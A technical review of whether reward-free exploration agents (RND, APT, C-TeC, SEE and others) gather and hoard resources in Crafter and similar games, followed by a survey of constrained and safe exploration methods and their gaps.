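*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game that simplifies Minecraft. Each episode takes place in a new random world of 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, forests, lakes and caves. The agent sees only the 9 by 7 cells around it. Its levels of food, water and rest fall over time, and it loses health when one of them reaches zero or a monster attacks. The episode ends when the agent's health runs out or after 10,000 steps.

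The agent can collect saplings, wood, stone, coal, iron and diamonds, and can make three kinds of pickaxe and three kinds of sword. Many of these steps depend on earlier ones. To mine a diamond, the agent must

1. collect wood and place a table,
2. make a wooden pickaxe at the table and mine stone,
3. make a stone pickaxe and mine iron,
4. collect coal and build a furnace from stone,
5. make an iron pickaxe near the table and furnace.

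Crafter has 22 achievements, including these steps and others such as drinking, defeating a zombie and waking up safely. Each counts once per episode, however often the agent repeats it. An agent that plants a sapling right after collecting it gets the same credit for collecting it as one that keeps it until the episode ends.

Owning a tool is also weak evidence of hoarding, because none of the game's 17 actions lets an agent put a tool down. An agent that makes a pickaxe keeps it until the episode ends. Holding materials is stronger evidence, since the agent could use them to make tables, tools and walls.

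Craftax-Classic is a faster version of Crafter that runs on graphics processors, so researchers can train agents for billions of steps. Its agents usually receive a list of 1,345 numbers describing their surroundings, status and inventory, whereas Hafner's agents learned from images. Results from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

The table lists the main agents that researchers have trained in either version without the game's reward.

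| Agent | What its reward favours | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| RND | Observations unlike those seen before | 1 million, and 1 billion in a later test |
| Plan2Explore | Situations from which a learned model of the world expects to gain information | 1 million |
| NovelD | Moving from familiar to unfamiliar observations | 1 million |
| APT | State entropy, in a learned representation | 1 million |
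| C-TeC | Futures that are hard to predict | 1 billion |
| SEE | Empowerment over the inventory | 2 billion |

Only APT maximizes state entropy.

### The first reward-free agents

Hafner (2021) trained RND and Plan2Explore for a million steps each, with ten seeds, and compared them with random actions. The table below gives the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocked each achievement. The last column comes from 100 games played by five people who had read the instructions and practised for several hours.

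| Achievement | Random actions | RND | Plan2Explore | Practised people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a sapling | 50.2% | 34.1% | 25.5% | 67% |
| Plant a sapling | 44.6% | 21.4% | 14.0% | 24% |
| Wake up | 93.6% | 7.8% | 47.8% | 73% |
| Drink | 9.3% | 52.1% | 48.7% | 92% |
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 100% |
| Place a table | 4.4% | 16.7% | 16.3% | 100% |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 0.3% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 100% |
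| Collect stone | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Collect coal | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 86% |
| Collect iron | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53% |
| Achievements per episode (sum of all 22 rates) | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 13.9 |
| Crafter score | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 50.5% |

RND's advantage over random actions grows with each step from wood to tools. RND collected wood in twice as many episodes, placed a table in nearly four times as many, and made a wooden pickaxe in about eight times as many. But the agent can fail at each step, so RND still mined stone in fewer than one episode in a hundred.

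In the two summary rows, the reward-free agents RND and Plan2Explore have higher Crafter scores than random actions but unlock fewer achievements per episode. The measures differ because the score is a kind of geometric mean of the success rates, which gives most weight to rare achievements. Raising an achievement from 0% to 1% of episodes adds 13 times as much to the average logarithm behind the score as raising one from 90% to 95%. Most of the shortfall in achievements per episode comes from saplings and sleep, which random actions achieve often.

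RND did even worse at the end of training. Over the last 100,000 steps, it averaged a return of 0.7 under the game's own reward, which it never saw during training, compared with 2.1 for random actions. The game gives 1 point for each new achievement and subtracts 0.1 for each health point lost. Hafner had expected that agents without a task might lose interest in an activity after doing it a few times, and designed the Crafter score to credit them for the activity anyway. RND's low final return fits an agent that tries things and moves on better than one that builds up supplies, though it could also mean that the agent died sooner.

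The sapling rows give weak evidence that the trained agents keep saplings rather than use them. The random agent planted in 89% of the episodes in which it had collected a sapling, compared with 63% for RND and 55% for Plan2Explore. Planting is the only way to use a sapling, so the trained agents ended some episodes with saplings they never used. But the random agent tries to plant at about one step in 17 regardless of what it holds, so the difference could mean only that the trained agents chose that action less often.

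Both trained agents estimated the value of their intrinsic reward as if it continued after death, which weakens the incentive to survive. When they died, they lost only their inventory and position and restarted in a new random world.

In Hafner's experiments, an agent trained on Crafter's reward used resources in sophisticated ways. After 50 million steps, DreamerV2, which plans with a learned model of the world, dug shelters and closed their entrances with stones, built bridges across lakes, and sometimes grew and defended plantations of saplings to secure its food supply. Crafter rewards each new achievement and penalizes lost health, so these behaviors are evidence about agents with a task.

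### Children, adults and a state-entropy agent

The only test of a state-entropy agent in Crafter comes from Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*. They analysed how 26 children aged eight or older and 24 adults played the game for up to 20 minutes. Nobody told the players the goal or showed them a score. The team lengthened the days and removed five of the most advanced actions, so that people could learn the game in one session with an ordinary controller. Of the players, 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had already played Minecraft.

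The team also trained two intrinsically motivated agents, APT and NovelD, and an agent rewarded for achievements and health, with 13 seeds each and a million steps per run. Adults explored better than APT and NovelD on every score, including the share of achievements unlocked and the share of the map visited. The rewarded agent beat APT and NovelD on most scores.

Lidayan and colleagues then measured how closely each player's behaviour matched three objectives. They defined a state by the kind of cell the player was facing, the contents of the inventory and any increase in a status such as food. They left out steps in which the player only moved. On this measure, APT had lower entropy than the other trained agents, although its objective was to maximise entropy.

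They call the result surprising, and at least three differences could explain it.

- APT maximized a different entropy. Its reward came from distances in a learned representation of everything it received, including the terrain in view. An agent that keeps walking through varied terrain could do well by that measure and still have the same few items in its inventory.
- A million steps is a short run for this method. Liu and Abbeel pretrained APT for at least five times as long.
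- All the agents used the Rainbow learning algorithm, which differs from the one on which Liu and Abbeel built APT.

The result is therefore evidence that maximizing state entropy in a general-purpose representation does not soon lead to gathering in Crafter. It does not show what would happen with coverage measured over the inventory, or with a thousand times as much training.

The study is best known for finding that entropy rose quickly and then levelled off in both people and agents, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that varied states could guide exploration early on and control could guide it later.

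At least part of this pattern comes from how they computed the two quantities. Entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of evenly visited states, but their empowerment measure adds up the empowerment of every state. When a player goes from visiting 100 states equally often to visiting 200, entropy rises from 4.6 to 5.3 nats, while the summed empowerment doubles if the new states are as controllable as the old ones.

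The sum can rise even when the player has learned almost no control. The team estimated what each action does from each player's own recorded steps, and assumed that an untried action was equally likely to lead to any state. Suppose a player enters a new state and tries one action, which has no effect. In this estimate, that action has one certain outcome and all the others have random outcomes. With many possible states, the outcome alone would nearly always show whether the player had taken the known action or one of the others, so the new state adds close to ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This would also produce the curved relationship that the team found between the two measures, in which empowerment climbs more steeply for players with high entropy.

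Human achievement scores rose with both entropy and empowerment but not with information gain. This result is less informative than it seems because the inventory is part of the state. Collecting the first piece of coal unlocks an achievement and also necessarily puts the player in a new state.

The study reports each player's total diversity and achievements, but not how much wood or stone players carried over time. We therefore can't tell whether people stockpiled, though their inventories became more varied.

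### C-TeC in Craftax-Classic

Mohamed and colleagues trained C-TeC, which rewards unpredictable futures, in Craftax-Classic for a billion steps, a thousand times as many as in the work described above. They compared it with RND, ICM, random actions and E3B, which gives a bonus for observations unlike those from earlier in the same episode. All the trained agents used the same learning algorithm. C-TeC had the highest sum of success rates across the 22 achievements.

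The team suggests that C-TeC explores well because it takes into account what could follow from a state. In a separate test in Crafter, C-TeC clearly outperformed ETD, whose reward is based on earlier states, and the team attributes the difference to this contrast. The test favoured C-TeC in one respect, because the team tried several configurations of C-TeC and kept the best but ran ETD with the settings from its original paper.

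In Craftax-Classic, however, C-TeC hardly looked ahead. The discount factor for choosing future states was 0.3, compared with 0.99 in most of the robot experiments. With 0.3, the current state and the next two get 97% of the weight. This gives an agent little direct incentive to collect wood for a pickaxe it might need 50 steps later. If it does collect the wood for that purpose, the incentive has to come from its ordinary planning over future rewards, which used a discount factor of 0.99.

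C-TeC's objective is not state entropy either, because the ideal version of its reward can favour familiar places over rare ones. Mohamed and colleagues tested APT in their robot experiments but not in Craftax-Classic, so their results do not show how a state-entropy agent would do there with a billion steps.

The achievement count also doesn't show whether C-TeC hoards resources. The agent must have gathered some, because making a table requires wood and mining stone requires a pickaxe. But the sum of success rates does not increase when the agent holds more than it needs, and the paper does not report the agent's inventory.

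### An agent that maximizes empowerment over its inventory

*Scaling Empowered Agents* gives the clearest example of reward-free gathering. Its method, SEE (Skills Estimate Empowerment), trains two policies. The first moves the agent to a state with many options. The second then carries out a skill, which the algorithm picks by drawing a random direction z on a 16-dimensional sphere.

A classifier predicts the skill z from the change in the agent's inventory between the start of the skill and a point about 20 steps later on average. If its predictions are accurate, the skills lead to recognizably different inventories, and the agent has many options from that starting point. The algorithm averages the estimated values of eight skills and uses the result as the first policy's reward. In training, every run has 100 steps under the first policy and up to 900 under the second.

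The agents unlocked 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements per run, averaged over five seeds and 128 test worlds. The paper compares this with about 5.5 for the best earlier intrinsic method, a figure it takes from the C-TeC paper. The training budgets only partly match.

| | C-TeC | SEE |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the agent's own runs | 1 billion | 2 billion, with 7 to 8 achievements from 1 billion onwards |
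| Extra simulated steps to train the classifier | None | 0.9 for each ordinary step |
| Total simulated steps at the 1 billion mark | 1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Learning algorithm | PPO with memory | PQN with memory |

The extra steps come from copying the game's state when the second policy takes over, then playing out new skills from the copy. C-TeC does not need a simulator that can copy states. *Scaling Empowered Agents* also did not rerun C-TeC, so differences in the learning algorithm and the test procedure could account for some of the gap.

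SEE's skill reward has a correction term that makes its value a valid lower bound on empowerment, but the term discourages exploration, so SEE leaves it out at first and phases it in between 600 million and 1.6 billion steps. With the full correction from the start, the agent unlocked far fewer achievements. Without any correction it unlocked more than nine, the highest number in the paper, but its values no longer estimated empowerment. At 1 billion steps, where SEE is compared with C-TeC, the correction was at 40% strength, so some of SEE's advantage may come from exploring well rather than from seeking control.

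#### What the agents gathered

The first policy learned to collect materials such as wood and saplings, and in an illustrated run it also built a table and a wooden sword within its 100 steps. From that point, different skills mined stone, built a furnace, made a pickaxe, planted a sapling or defeated an enemy. Estimated empowerment rose in the first phase and fell in the second, which the paper describes as accruing and spending power. These examples come from individual runs.

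Gathering was partly built into the objective, because the classifier received only 12 inventory features, which matches the game's six materials and six tools. These inputs excluded health, hunger and thirst because an agent could otherwise gain empowerment from skills such as deliberately losing health. The reward depends on how many different inventories the agent could soon produce, not directly on owning wood. For example, an agent that has wood and is standing beside a table can make a sword or a pickaxe, or keep the wood.

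This choice strongly affected behaviour in the paper's robot experiments. When the researchers defined empowerment over all 42 features of the state, the four-legged robot walked to the centre of its arena. When they defined it only over the position of a ball in the arena, the robot went to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions. An agent in Crafter whose empowerment depended on its position might likewise move to open ground rather than fill its inventory.

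The short horizon also favours carrying supplies. If gathering wood takes much longer than 20 steps, an agent without wood can reach fewer inventories within the horizon. Over hundreds of steps, the agent would have time to gather wood, so already having it would matter less, as with the key in the previous section.

#### Shelters and survival

Early in training, the agents surrounded themselves with plants and tables at night, when enemies appear. The paper calls these structures houses and shows selected examples from all five seeds. An agent could also build such a structure without seeking protection. Placing a table uses wood and planting uses a sapling, so skills that differ in how much they place produce different inventories, which the classifier rewards. Counting how often enemies reached the agent with and without its walls would distinguish between the two explanations.

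The agents also learned to avoid and kill zombies and skeletons. A comparison agent rewarded only with one point for every step it stayed alive learned survival skills but not the more complex crafting.

SEE comes closer to hoarding than any other agent in Crafter, since its first policy aims for a well-supplied position. But SEE switches to another policy after 100 steps, so we can't see how long the first would stay well supplied. It might keep adding to its stocks for the whole episode, or stop once it had enough for every skill it had learned.

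### Keys and rooms in Atari

The best-known evidence about keys comes from Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer needs keys to open doors. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained some agents without the game's score in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, which introduced RND. These agents still found new rooms and earned points, which the game gives for things like picking up keys and opening doors. They found more rooms when the intrinsic return included rewards from after the agent died.

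With the score added to the novelty reward, RND did better than the average human player and occasionally finished the first level. It usually failed to finish because it did not save keys. The level has four keys and six doors, each key opens only one door, and the last room is behind two doors, so the agent must leave two easier doors closed. Burda and colleagues found that RND had too little incentive to save keys and rarely did so. Opening a door immediately brings points and often new rooms, so a novelty-seeking agent tends to use a key as soon as it can.

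This only loosely fits the prediction that exploring agents treat holding resources as a temporary state. RND maximizes novelty rather than state entropy, and the agent in this test also received points for opening doors. An agent that exactly maximized state entropy over whole episodes would save the keys in some runs if that were the only way to reach the last room.

Rewarding novelty can lead agents to survive in the same way. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. They hid the end of each episode from the agents so that the reward would not include a built-in incentive to survive. Many agents still learned to survive for longer and score points, since dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Crafter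 weakens this incentive because it creates a new world after every death.

Go-Explore, from Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), comes closer to seeking coverage. It keeps an archive of distinct situations, returns to one, often one it has rarely visited, and explores from there. It averaged over 43,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, and over 650,000 when the designers used knowledge of the game to describe each situation. That description included the agent's position, the room, the level and the rooms where the agent had found the keys it was holding.

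In that version of Go-Explore, being in the same spot with and without a key counted as two different situations, so the algorithm had a reason to explore both. As in SEE, the designers wrote the resource into the definition of a state. Go-Explore also used the game's score to choose between routes to the same situation. Because it could return directly to saved states, its archive could contain many situations with keys even if no policy had learned to keep them.

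APT's Atari results are weak evidence about resource gathering. Liu and Abbeel report scores after the agents had trained on the game's reward, and these scores do not show what the agents collected beforehand. Atari is also a lenient test of exploration. Hafner notes that its games are nearly deterministic, so agents can more or less memorize a sequence of actions. An agent that has memorized a route past a key may not have learned that keys open doors.

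### Minecraft

In Minecraft, the agents best known for gathering resources and making tools used task rewards, human examples or goals chosen by a language model. DreamerV3 (Hafner and colleagues, 2023) learned to collect diamonds from scratch, but it received a reward for each of 12 items on the way. *Video PreTraining* (Baker and colleagues, 2022) first learned to imitate people from about 70,000 hours of online video, then used rewards for items leading to a diamond pickaxe.

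Voyager (Wang and colleagues, 2023) had no reward of this kind. The language model GPT-4 was instructed to discover as many diverse things as possible, and it proposed the tasks and wrote programs to carry them out. Voyager obtained 3.3 times as many different items as earlier language-model agents. The instruction resembles a coverage objective, but GPT-4 had already learned a great deal about the game from text, including which tools come first, so the result shows how a model gathers items when asked for variety in a familiar game.

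In an exploratory analysis, Lidayan and colleagues found a loose human parallel to choosing goals in words. Among ten children who talked to themselves while playing Crafter, those who more often mentioned a goal, such as needing wood, unlocked more achievements per episode (a correlation of 0.8).

The closest work to reward-free coverage in Minecraft is *Unsupervised Skill-Discovery and Skill-Learning in Minecraft* (Nieto, Creus and Giro-i-Nieto, 2021). Its agents learned basic navigation skills on simple maps using an information-based objective and no task reward. The method did not scale to realistic maps, and learning to navigate is not evidence of learning to gather resources.

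### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained a state-entropy maximizer at the scale of C-TeC or SEE and measured its inventory. Craftax-Classic makes this practical. A state-entropy agent could train there for a billion steps alongside RND, C-TeC and SEE, with the same learning algorithm and the same total number of simulated steps, counting any simulated from copied states.

The designers should run the state-entropy agent with at least two definitions of a state. If the state includes the inventory, gathering is almost guaranteed. The stricter test counts only the agent's position on the map. In Crafter, a player needs a pickaxe to dig through rock, and needs stone to build a bridge across water. If tools doubled the number of cells an agent could reach, they would raise its highest possible entropy by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. An agent that made a pickaxe and collected stone in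 this test would be gathering resources only to reach more places.

A third version could make rock and water impassable even with tools, which would remove the benefit of gathering. If an agent still gathered as much as before, it would be doing so for some other reason, such as chance or a side effect of learning.

After training, the researchers would fix each policy and record its stock of every material at every step, along with when it used them. These records could distinguish agents with the same achievement count. One agent might collect a few stones before each lake and cross with none left over, which would support the prediction for state entropy. Another might carry as many stones as it could throughout the episode, which would resemble the behaviour expected of an agent with short-horizon empowerment.

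The records should cover long episodes as well as the first few hundred steps. Collecting wood early helps nearly any agent in Crafter, so behavior under the different objectives should differ most after each agent has everything it needs. The records should also state how each episode ended, since death empties the inventory and can make a hoarding agent look as if it had used its supplies.

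## Exploring under safety constraints

An agent that maximizes state entropy earns the most reward in the states it visits least, which often include the dangerous ones. In the five-state world, the best unconstrained policy spends 29.2% of its time in C. If C is a pit the agent can't escape, 36% of its runs end there.

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for every step in C never keeps an entropy maximizer out completely, because the reward for an unvisited state has no upper limit. With a penalty of w, the best policy spends e^(−w) times as much time in C as in B, so even with a penalty of 5 it spends 0.7% as much time in C as in B. Designers would also have to guess which penalty gives an acceptable level of risk, so it is usually easier to set that level directly and let the algorithm find the penalty.

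### A budget for danger

Let c(s) be the cost of spending time in state s, such as 1 in a pit and 0 elsewhere, and let b be the budget. The constrained problem is

maximize H(d), subject to Σ d(s) c(s) ≤ b.

The constraint is linear in the visitation distribution, so the distributions that satisfy it still form a convex set. In a small, known environment, a convex solver can therefore handle this constraint as easily as the flow constraints.

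In larger environments, designers usually use the Lagrangian method, which puts a price w on cost. The agent maximizes

H(d) − w · (Σ d(s) c(s) − b),

and the algorithm adjusts the price after each round:

w ← max(0, w + λ · (cost − b)),

where λ is a step size. The price rises while the agent exceeds the budget and falls, though never below zero, while it stays within it.

Suppose we cap the time in C at 10%. The table starts with a penalty of zero, uses λ = 5, and assumes the agent finds the best policy for the current penalty in every round.

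| Round | Price | Probability of going to A | Time in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 29.2% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 14.6% |
| 3 | 1.19 | 0.36 | 12.1% |
| 4 | 1.29 | 0.37 | 11.0% |
| Limit | 1.41 | 0.37 | 10.0% |

At the final penalty of 1.41 on C, the agent gains equally from more time in B or in C, because B's reward, −ln 0.408, and C's, −ln 0.10 − 1.41, are both about 0.9. The cap on C also changes how much time the agent spends in the other states.

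| State | Without a cap | With time in C capped at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | 10% | 10% |
| s1 | 6.5% | 5.6% |
| A | 25.1% | 33.5% |
| B | 29.2% | 40.8% |
| C | 29.2% | 10% |
| Effective number of states | 4.37 | 3.88 |

Every policy in the first four rounds exceeds the limit, so the agent violates the constraint while learning to satisfy it. The limit is also an average over runs. An agent that enters C stays there, so a 10% share of discounted time means that 12% of runs end in the pit. A policy that meets the limit would therefore still lose about 12% of robots if each run used a new one.

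### CEM

*CEM* (Yang and Spaan, 2023) applies the Lagrangian method to agents that estimate entropy from samples. Its algorithm, Constrained Entropy Maximization, uses MEPOL's nearest-neighbour estimate and, like MEPOL, limits how far the state distribution can move in each update. After each batch of episodes, it compares the average safety cost per episode with the allowed limit and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier.

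CEM sums costs over a fixed number of steps without discounting. Yang and Spaan give the example of an electric vehicle whose budget is its battery capacity, since energy used late in a trip drains the battery as much as energy used early. Undiscounted costs are a noisy training signal over long episodes, so CEM uses discounted costs to improve the policy and undiscounted costs to set the penalty weight. In long episodes the discounted and undiscounted totals are roughly proportional, so the substitution mostly rescales that weight.

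The experiments used five environments with ten random seeds each, and every unsafe step incurred a cost of 1. In the simplest environment, the agent moved around a plane with a hazard in the middle. In two others, a car in a valley had to avoid going too far left, and a cart balancing a pole had to stay within a set region. The two hardest came from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Their observations had 36 and 56 numbers, and the robots had to avoid hazards, a vase, moving objects and a wrong button.

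MEPOL explored widely in all five environments, but it covered unsafe areas and exceeded the cost budget. Two versions of soft actor-critic with a penalty on cost learned to act safely. One maximized action entropy alone, and the other also received a nearest-neighbour reward. Both stayed well inside the safe area and explored poorly in the plane and in the Safety Gym tasks. Of the four methods, only CEM ended training with both high state entropy and costs within the budget.

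Yang and Spaan also argue that CEM converges close to the best solution. They assume that each policy update comes within a fixed error of the best policy for the current safety weight, which gradient steps on a neural network do not guarantee.

### A guarantee for the final policy

When the penalty coefficient keeps adjusting, the policy can swing back and forth across the safety limit during training. Suppose the limit on time spent in C is 10%, and the policy alternates between 5% and 15%. It meets the limit on average, but if training stops at 15%, the deployed policy exceeds the limit by half. Averaging the policies' network weights does not fix this, because it does not average their behaviour.

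*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* therefore replaces the moving price with a fixed penalty on the squared excess. Its agent maximizes

H(d) − β · max(0, cost − b)²,

where H is the entropy of state-action pairs. Staying under the budget costs nothing, and the penalty grows faster the further the agent goes over it. In the five-state world, using state entropy, the best policy spends 14.7% of its time in C at β = 10, 10.7% at β = 100 and 10.07% at β = 1,000. The policy always goes slightly over the limit, since the penalty has no effect until it does. Designers who need a strict limit can set b a little lower.

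The method estimates the policy's visits from a batch of runs, turns the gradients of the entropy and the penalty into rewards, and takes one policy-gradient step. The paper proves that, in expectation, the final policy, not just an average over training, comes within ε of the best entropy and exceeds the limit by at most ε. The proof requires β to grow in proportion to 1/ε and the number of runs in proportion to 1/ε⁶, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.1 takes a million runs and an error of 0.01 takes a trillion.

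The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Small changes in the visitation distribution correspond to small changes in the policy's parameters. The paper checks this for policies that store a separate number for each state and action, in environments where every state has some chance of being the starting state. The five-state world, which always starts in s0, does not qualify.
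- The objective is smooth, so the proof uses a smoothed entropy like that of Hazan and colleagues.
- A suitable finite price on cost exists. For linear limits such as the cap on C, it is enough that some policy satisfies the limit.

The tests compared the penalty method with a tuned version of the price method. The table gives the percentage of policies saved late in training that exceeded the limit by no more than 0.01.

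| Environment | Seeds | Penalty method | Price method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a safety limit | 10 | 92% | 51% |
| Cart that must swing up a pole while staying in a region | 5 | 94% | 53% |

The cart has continuous states and actions, so the theorem does not cover it. In the grid, varying β over several orders of magnitude hardly changed the final entropy, but convergence took about 2,200 training epochs at β = 0.005 and 10,000 at β = 100.

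The paper also handles constraints that are not based on costs. In one test, an agent had to keep its state visits close to those of a reference policy that always headed for the centre of a plane. Relaxing this constraint made the agent cover the plane more evenly.

### Staying safe while learning

CEM and the penalty method have guarantees only for the end of training, so they suit simulators, where mistakes do little harm. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulator to make later learning safer. It first trains a "guide" there with safety costs but no task reward, and lets it make mistakes. When the real task arrives, the guide helps a second policy, the "student", learn it.

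The student acts until it first incurs a cost, and the guide then controls the agent for the rest of the episode. The student also gets a reward for imitating the guide, scaled by the current penalty weight on cost, so the guide's influence fades as the student becomes safer. Because the guide takes over only after an unsafe step, this works if the budget allows a few such steps per episode, but not if the first one destroys the robot.

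In three Safety Gym navigation tasks, with ten seeds each, this method was one of two that stayed within the budget throughout training on the new task. The other relied on an expert already trained for that task. A policy that had been safe in the simulator did not stay safe when its training continued. The guide was rewarded for the distance moved at each step, and Yang and colleagues leave state entropy to future work.

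Yang and Spaan ran that test with three different guides. A CEM guide helped the student learn quickly and safely. A MEPOL guide also helped it learn quickly but didn't clearly make it safer, though the team had switched off the rescue because this guide was itself unsafe. A guide that maximized only action entropy kept the student safe, but the student did worse at the task than one that learned from scratch, so a guide that explores too little can hurt performance.

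*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, an algorithm that intervenes before the cost occurs. It starts with a cautious policy that is known to be safe but performs poorly. At every step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. For example, with a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the agent may try an action with an estimated future cost of 3 but not one with 4.5.

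In SOOPER, the agent learns in a model of the world, where a run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would have earned, which gives it a reason to find better behaviour that doesn't trigger the takeover. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode, assuming smooth dynamics with known limits on how fast they change, well-behaved noise, and a safe starting policy. A single unlucky episode can still exceed the budget, because the budget applies to expected cost. SOOPER explores to earn a task reward. ActSafe, an earlier method they describe, also guarantees safety but explores without a task reward.

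### Keeping a way back

A cost budget requires designers to know which states are dangerous. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) instead defines an agent as safe if, when recalled at a random moment, it can return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability δ.

When the dynamics are known, this is another linear limit on visits. Let v(s) be the highest probability with which any policy can return from s to the start. If the recall time follows the geometric distribution used to define d, the constraint is

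Σ d(s) v(s) ≥ δ.

In the eight-cell ring, the agent can always return, so the constraint has no effect. In the five-state world, no state leads back to s0, so the sum is 10% under every policy, and no policy meets a higher requirement. Such a requirement rules out A and B as well as C, though nobody labelled them dangerous.

The problem becomes much harder when the agent doesn't know the dynamics. Suppose a cellar door is equally likely to be always unlocked or always locked from the inside. An agent that plans with average probabilities treats each push as having a 50% chance of opening the door, so it expects to get out by pushing repeatedly. But it has a 50% chance of being trapped, however many times it pushes. Knowing that some way out exists is not enough either. If the exit is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the wrong choice is fatal, an agent that can't tell which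 side has the exit is not safe.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that even deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Their algorithm plans with average probabilities but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain move, which gives a lower bound on the true chance that the agent can return. It may reject some safe policies, but it never accepts an unsafe one if the agent's beliefs are sound. The agent updates its beliefs and plans again after every step.

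One test of the method used a simulated rover that explored two square kilometres of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. It was rewarded for learning the height of the terrain, not for state entropy.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
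| 70% | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The rover without a constraint learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover with a 98% requirement computed with average probabilities did as badly. These results come from a single area, but the constrained agent also uncovered more of the map in randomly generated grids. Safety and exploration conflict less in a world with traps, since an agent that is stuck can't explore.

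### Forbidden actions

The most direct protection blocks dangerous actions. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule that states which actions are allowed in each state. If the policy proposes a forbidden action, the system replaces it with the closest allowed one before the agent acts. The agent also considers only allowed actions when it estimates future rewards, and the paper proves that these estimates still converge. The paper's agents learned to play Atari games for a task reward, so the results do not show how blocking affects coverage.

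If a rule blocks the move from s1 to C, the best policy in the five-state world goes to A with probability 0.42, and its effective number of states falls to 3.03. Relative to the unconstrained case, capping C at 10% lowers the effective number of states by about 0.5, and removing C lowers it by about 1.3.

A safety rule has to look ahead, because if it forbids only driving off a cliff, a car already going too fast to stop may have no allowed action left. The return constraint accounts for this by lowering v(s) for every state from which the agent could no longer return home. Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of forbidden moves cannot always replace this constraint, because the same move can be part of a safe policy or an unsafe one, depending on what the agent does next.

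| Method | What it limits | Protection during training | What designers need first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Spaan | Average cost per episode | No | A cost signal |
| *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* | Cost or another convex function of visits | No | A cost signal |
| Yang and colleagues | Average cost per episode | On later tasks, in tests | A simulator with the same costs |
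| Wendl and colleagues | Expected cost in every episode | Yes, with high probability | A safe starting policy |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | Chance of being unable to return | Yes, to the chosen level | Sound beliefs about the dynamics |
| Cai and colleagues | Every action | Yes | A correct rule for every state |

### Caps on what an agent holds

The same budget can limit resource gathering. If the cost is 1 in every state where the agent holds an item and 0 elsewhere, b caps the share of time the agent can hold it. In the earlier example, 10 states don't need the key and 30 do. The agent could pick up the key or put it down at any time, and it held the key 75% of the time. The table shows the effect of a cap when every step counts equally.

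| Cap on time with the key | Effective number of states | Price on holding the key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 |
| 50% | 34.6 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 23.1 | 2.20 |
| 10% | 15.4 | 3.30 |
| 0% | 10 | No finite price is enough |

The coverage the agent loses as the cap tightens also measures how strongly the objective favours holding the key. The experiments with CEM and the penalty method limited where the agents went and what they hit, but not what they held, so no experiment has yet tested how reliably trained agents would respect such a cap.

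An average cap is a weak limit on hoarding. An agent that can't put the key down can meet a 25% cap over many runs by taking the key near the start of one run in four. For a resource that comes in units, the cap could apply to the average number of units held. For the earlier agent that can hold 0 to 9 units, capping the average stock at 2 lowers the share of time it has a full stock from 10% to 1.2%. To rule out large stocks completely, designers would have to block the action that adds a unit.

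Other safety constraints can push an agent towards holding more resources. A rover that must always be able to drive home has to keep a larger reserve of charge the further it explores. The effect depends on how the designers define "home". If home is a starting state that includes an empty inventory, the agent can't take anything that it can't put down again, but if home is only a position, the agent can take anything.

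### Harms with no cost

Wendl and colleagues argue that separating costs from rewards keeps an agent from gaining a high reward through harmful behaviour, but this holds only for harm that the cost function includes. Omissions are especially serious for an entropy maximizer. A mixture of two policies that stay within the cost budget also stays within it, so, as in the unconstrained case, the best policy visits every state it can reach, here within the budget. These include any harmful states to which the designers forgot to assign a cost, which a reward-seeking agent would have no particular reason to visit.

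If a cost function omits a hazard, constraining that cost can increase exposure to the hazard. In the five-state world, capping C raised B's share from 29.2% to 40.8%. If B is also a pit but has no cost, the measured cost falls by two-thirds, while the total time in the two pits falls only from 58% to 51%.

Caps on holdings have the same gap. An agent with a limit on how long it can carry a key could unlock a door, prop it open and put the key down, keeping nearly all the access the key provides while staying well under the cap. Counting states with the door open as holding the key would close this loophole, but the designer would have to anticipate it.
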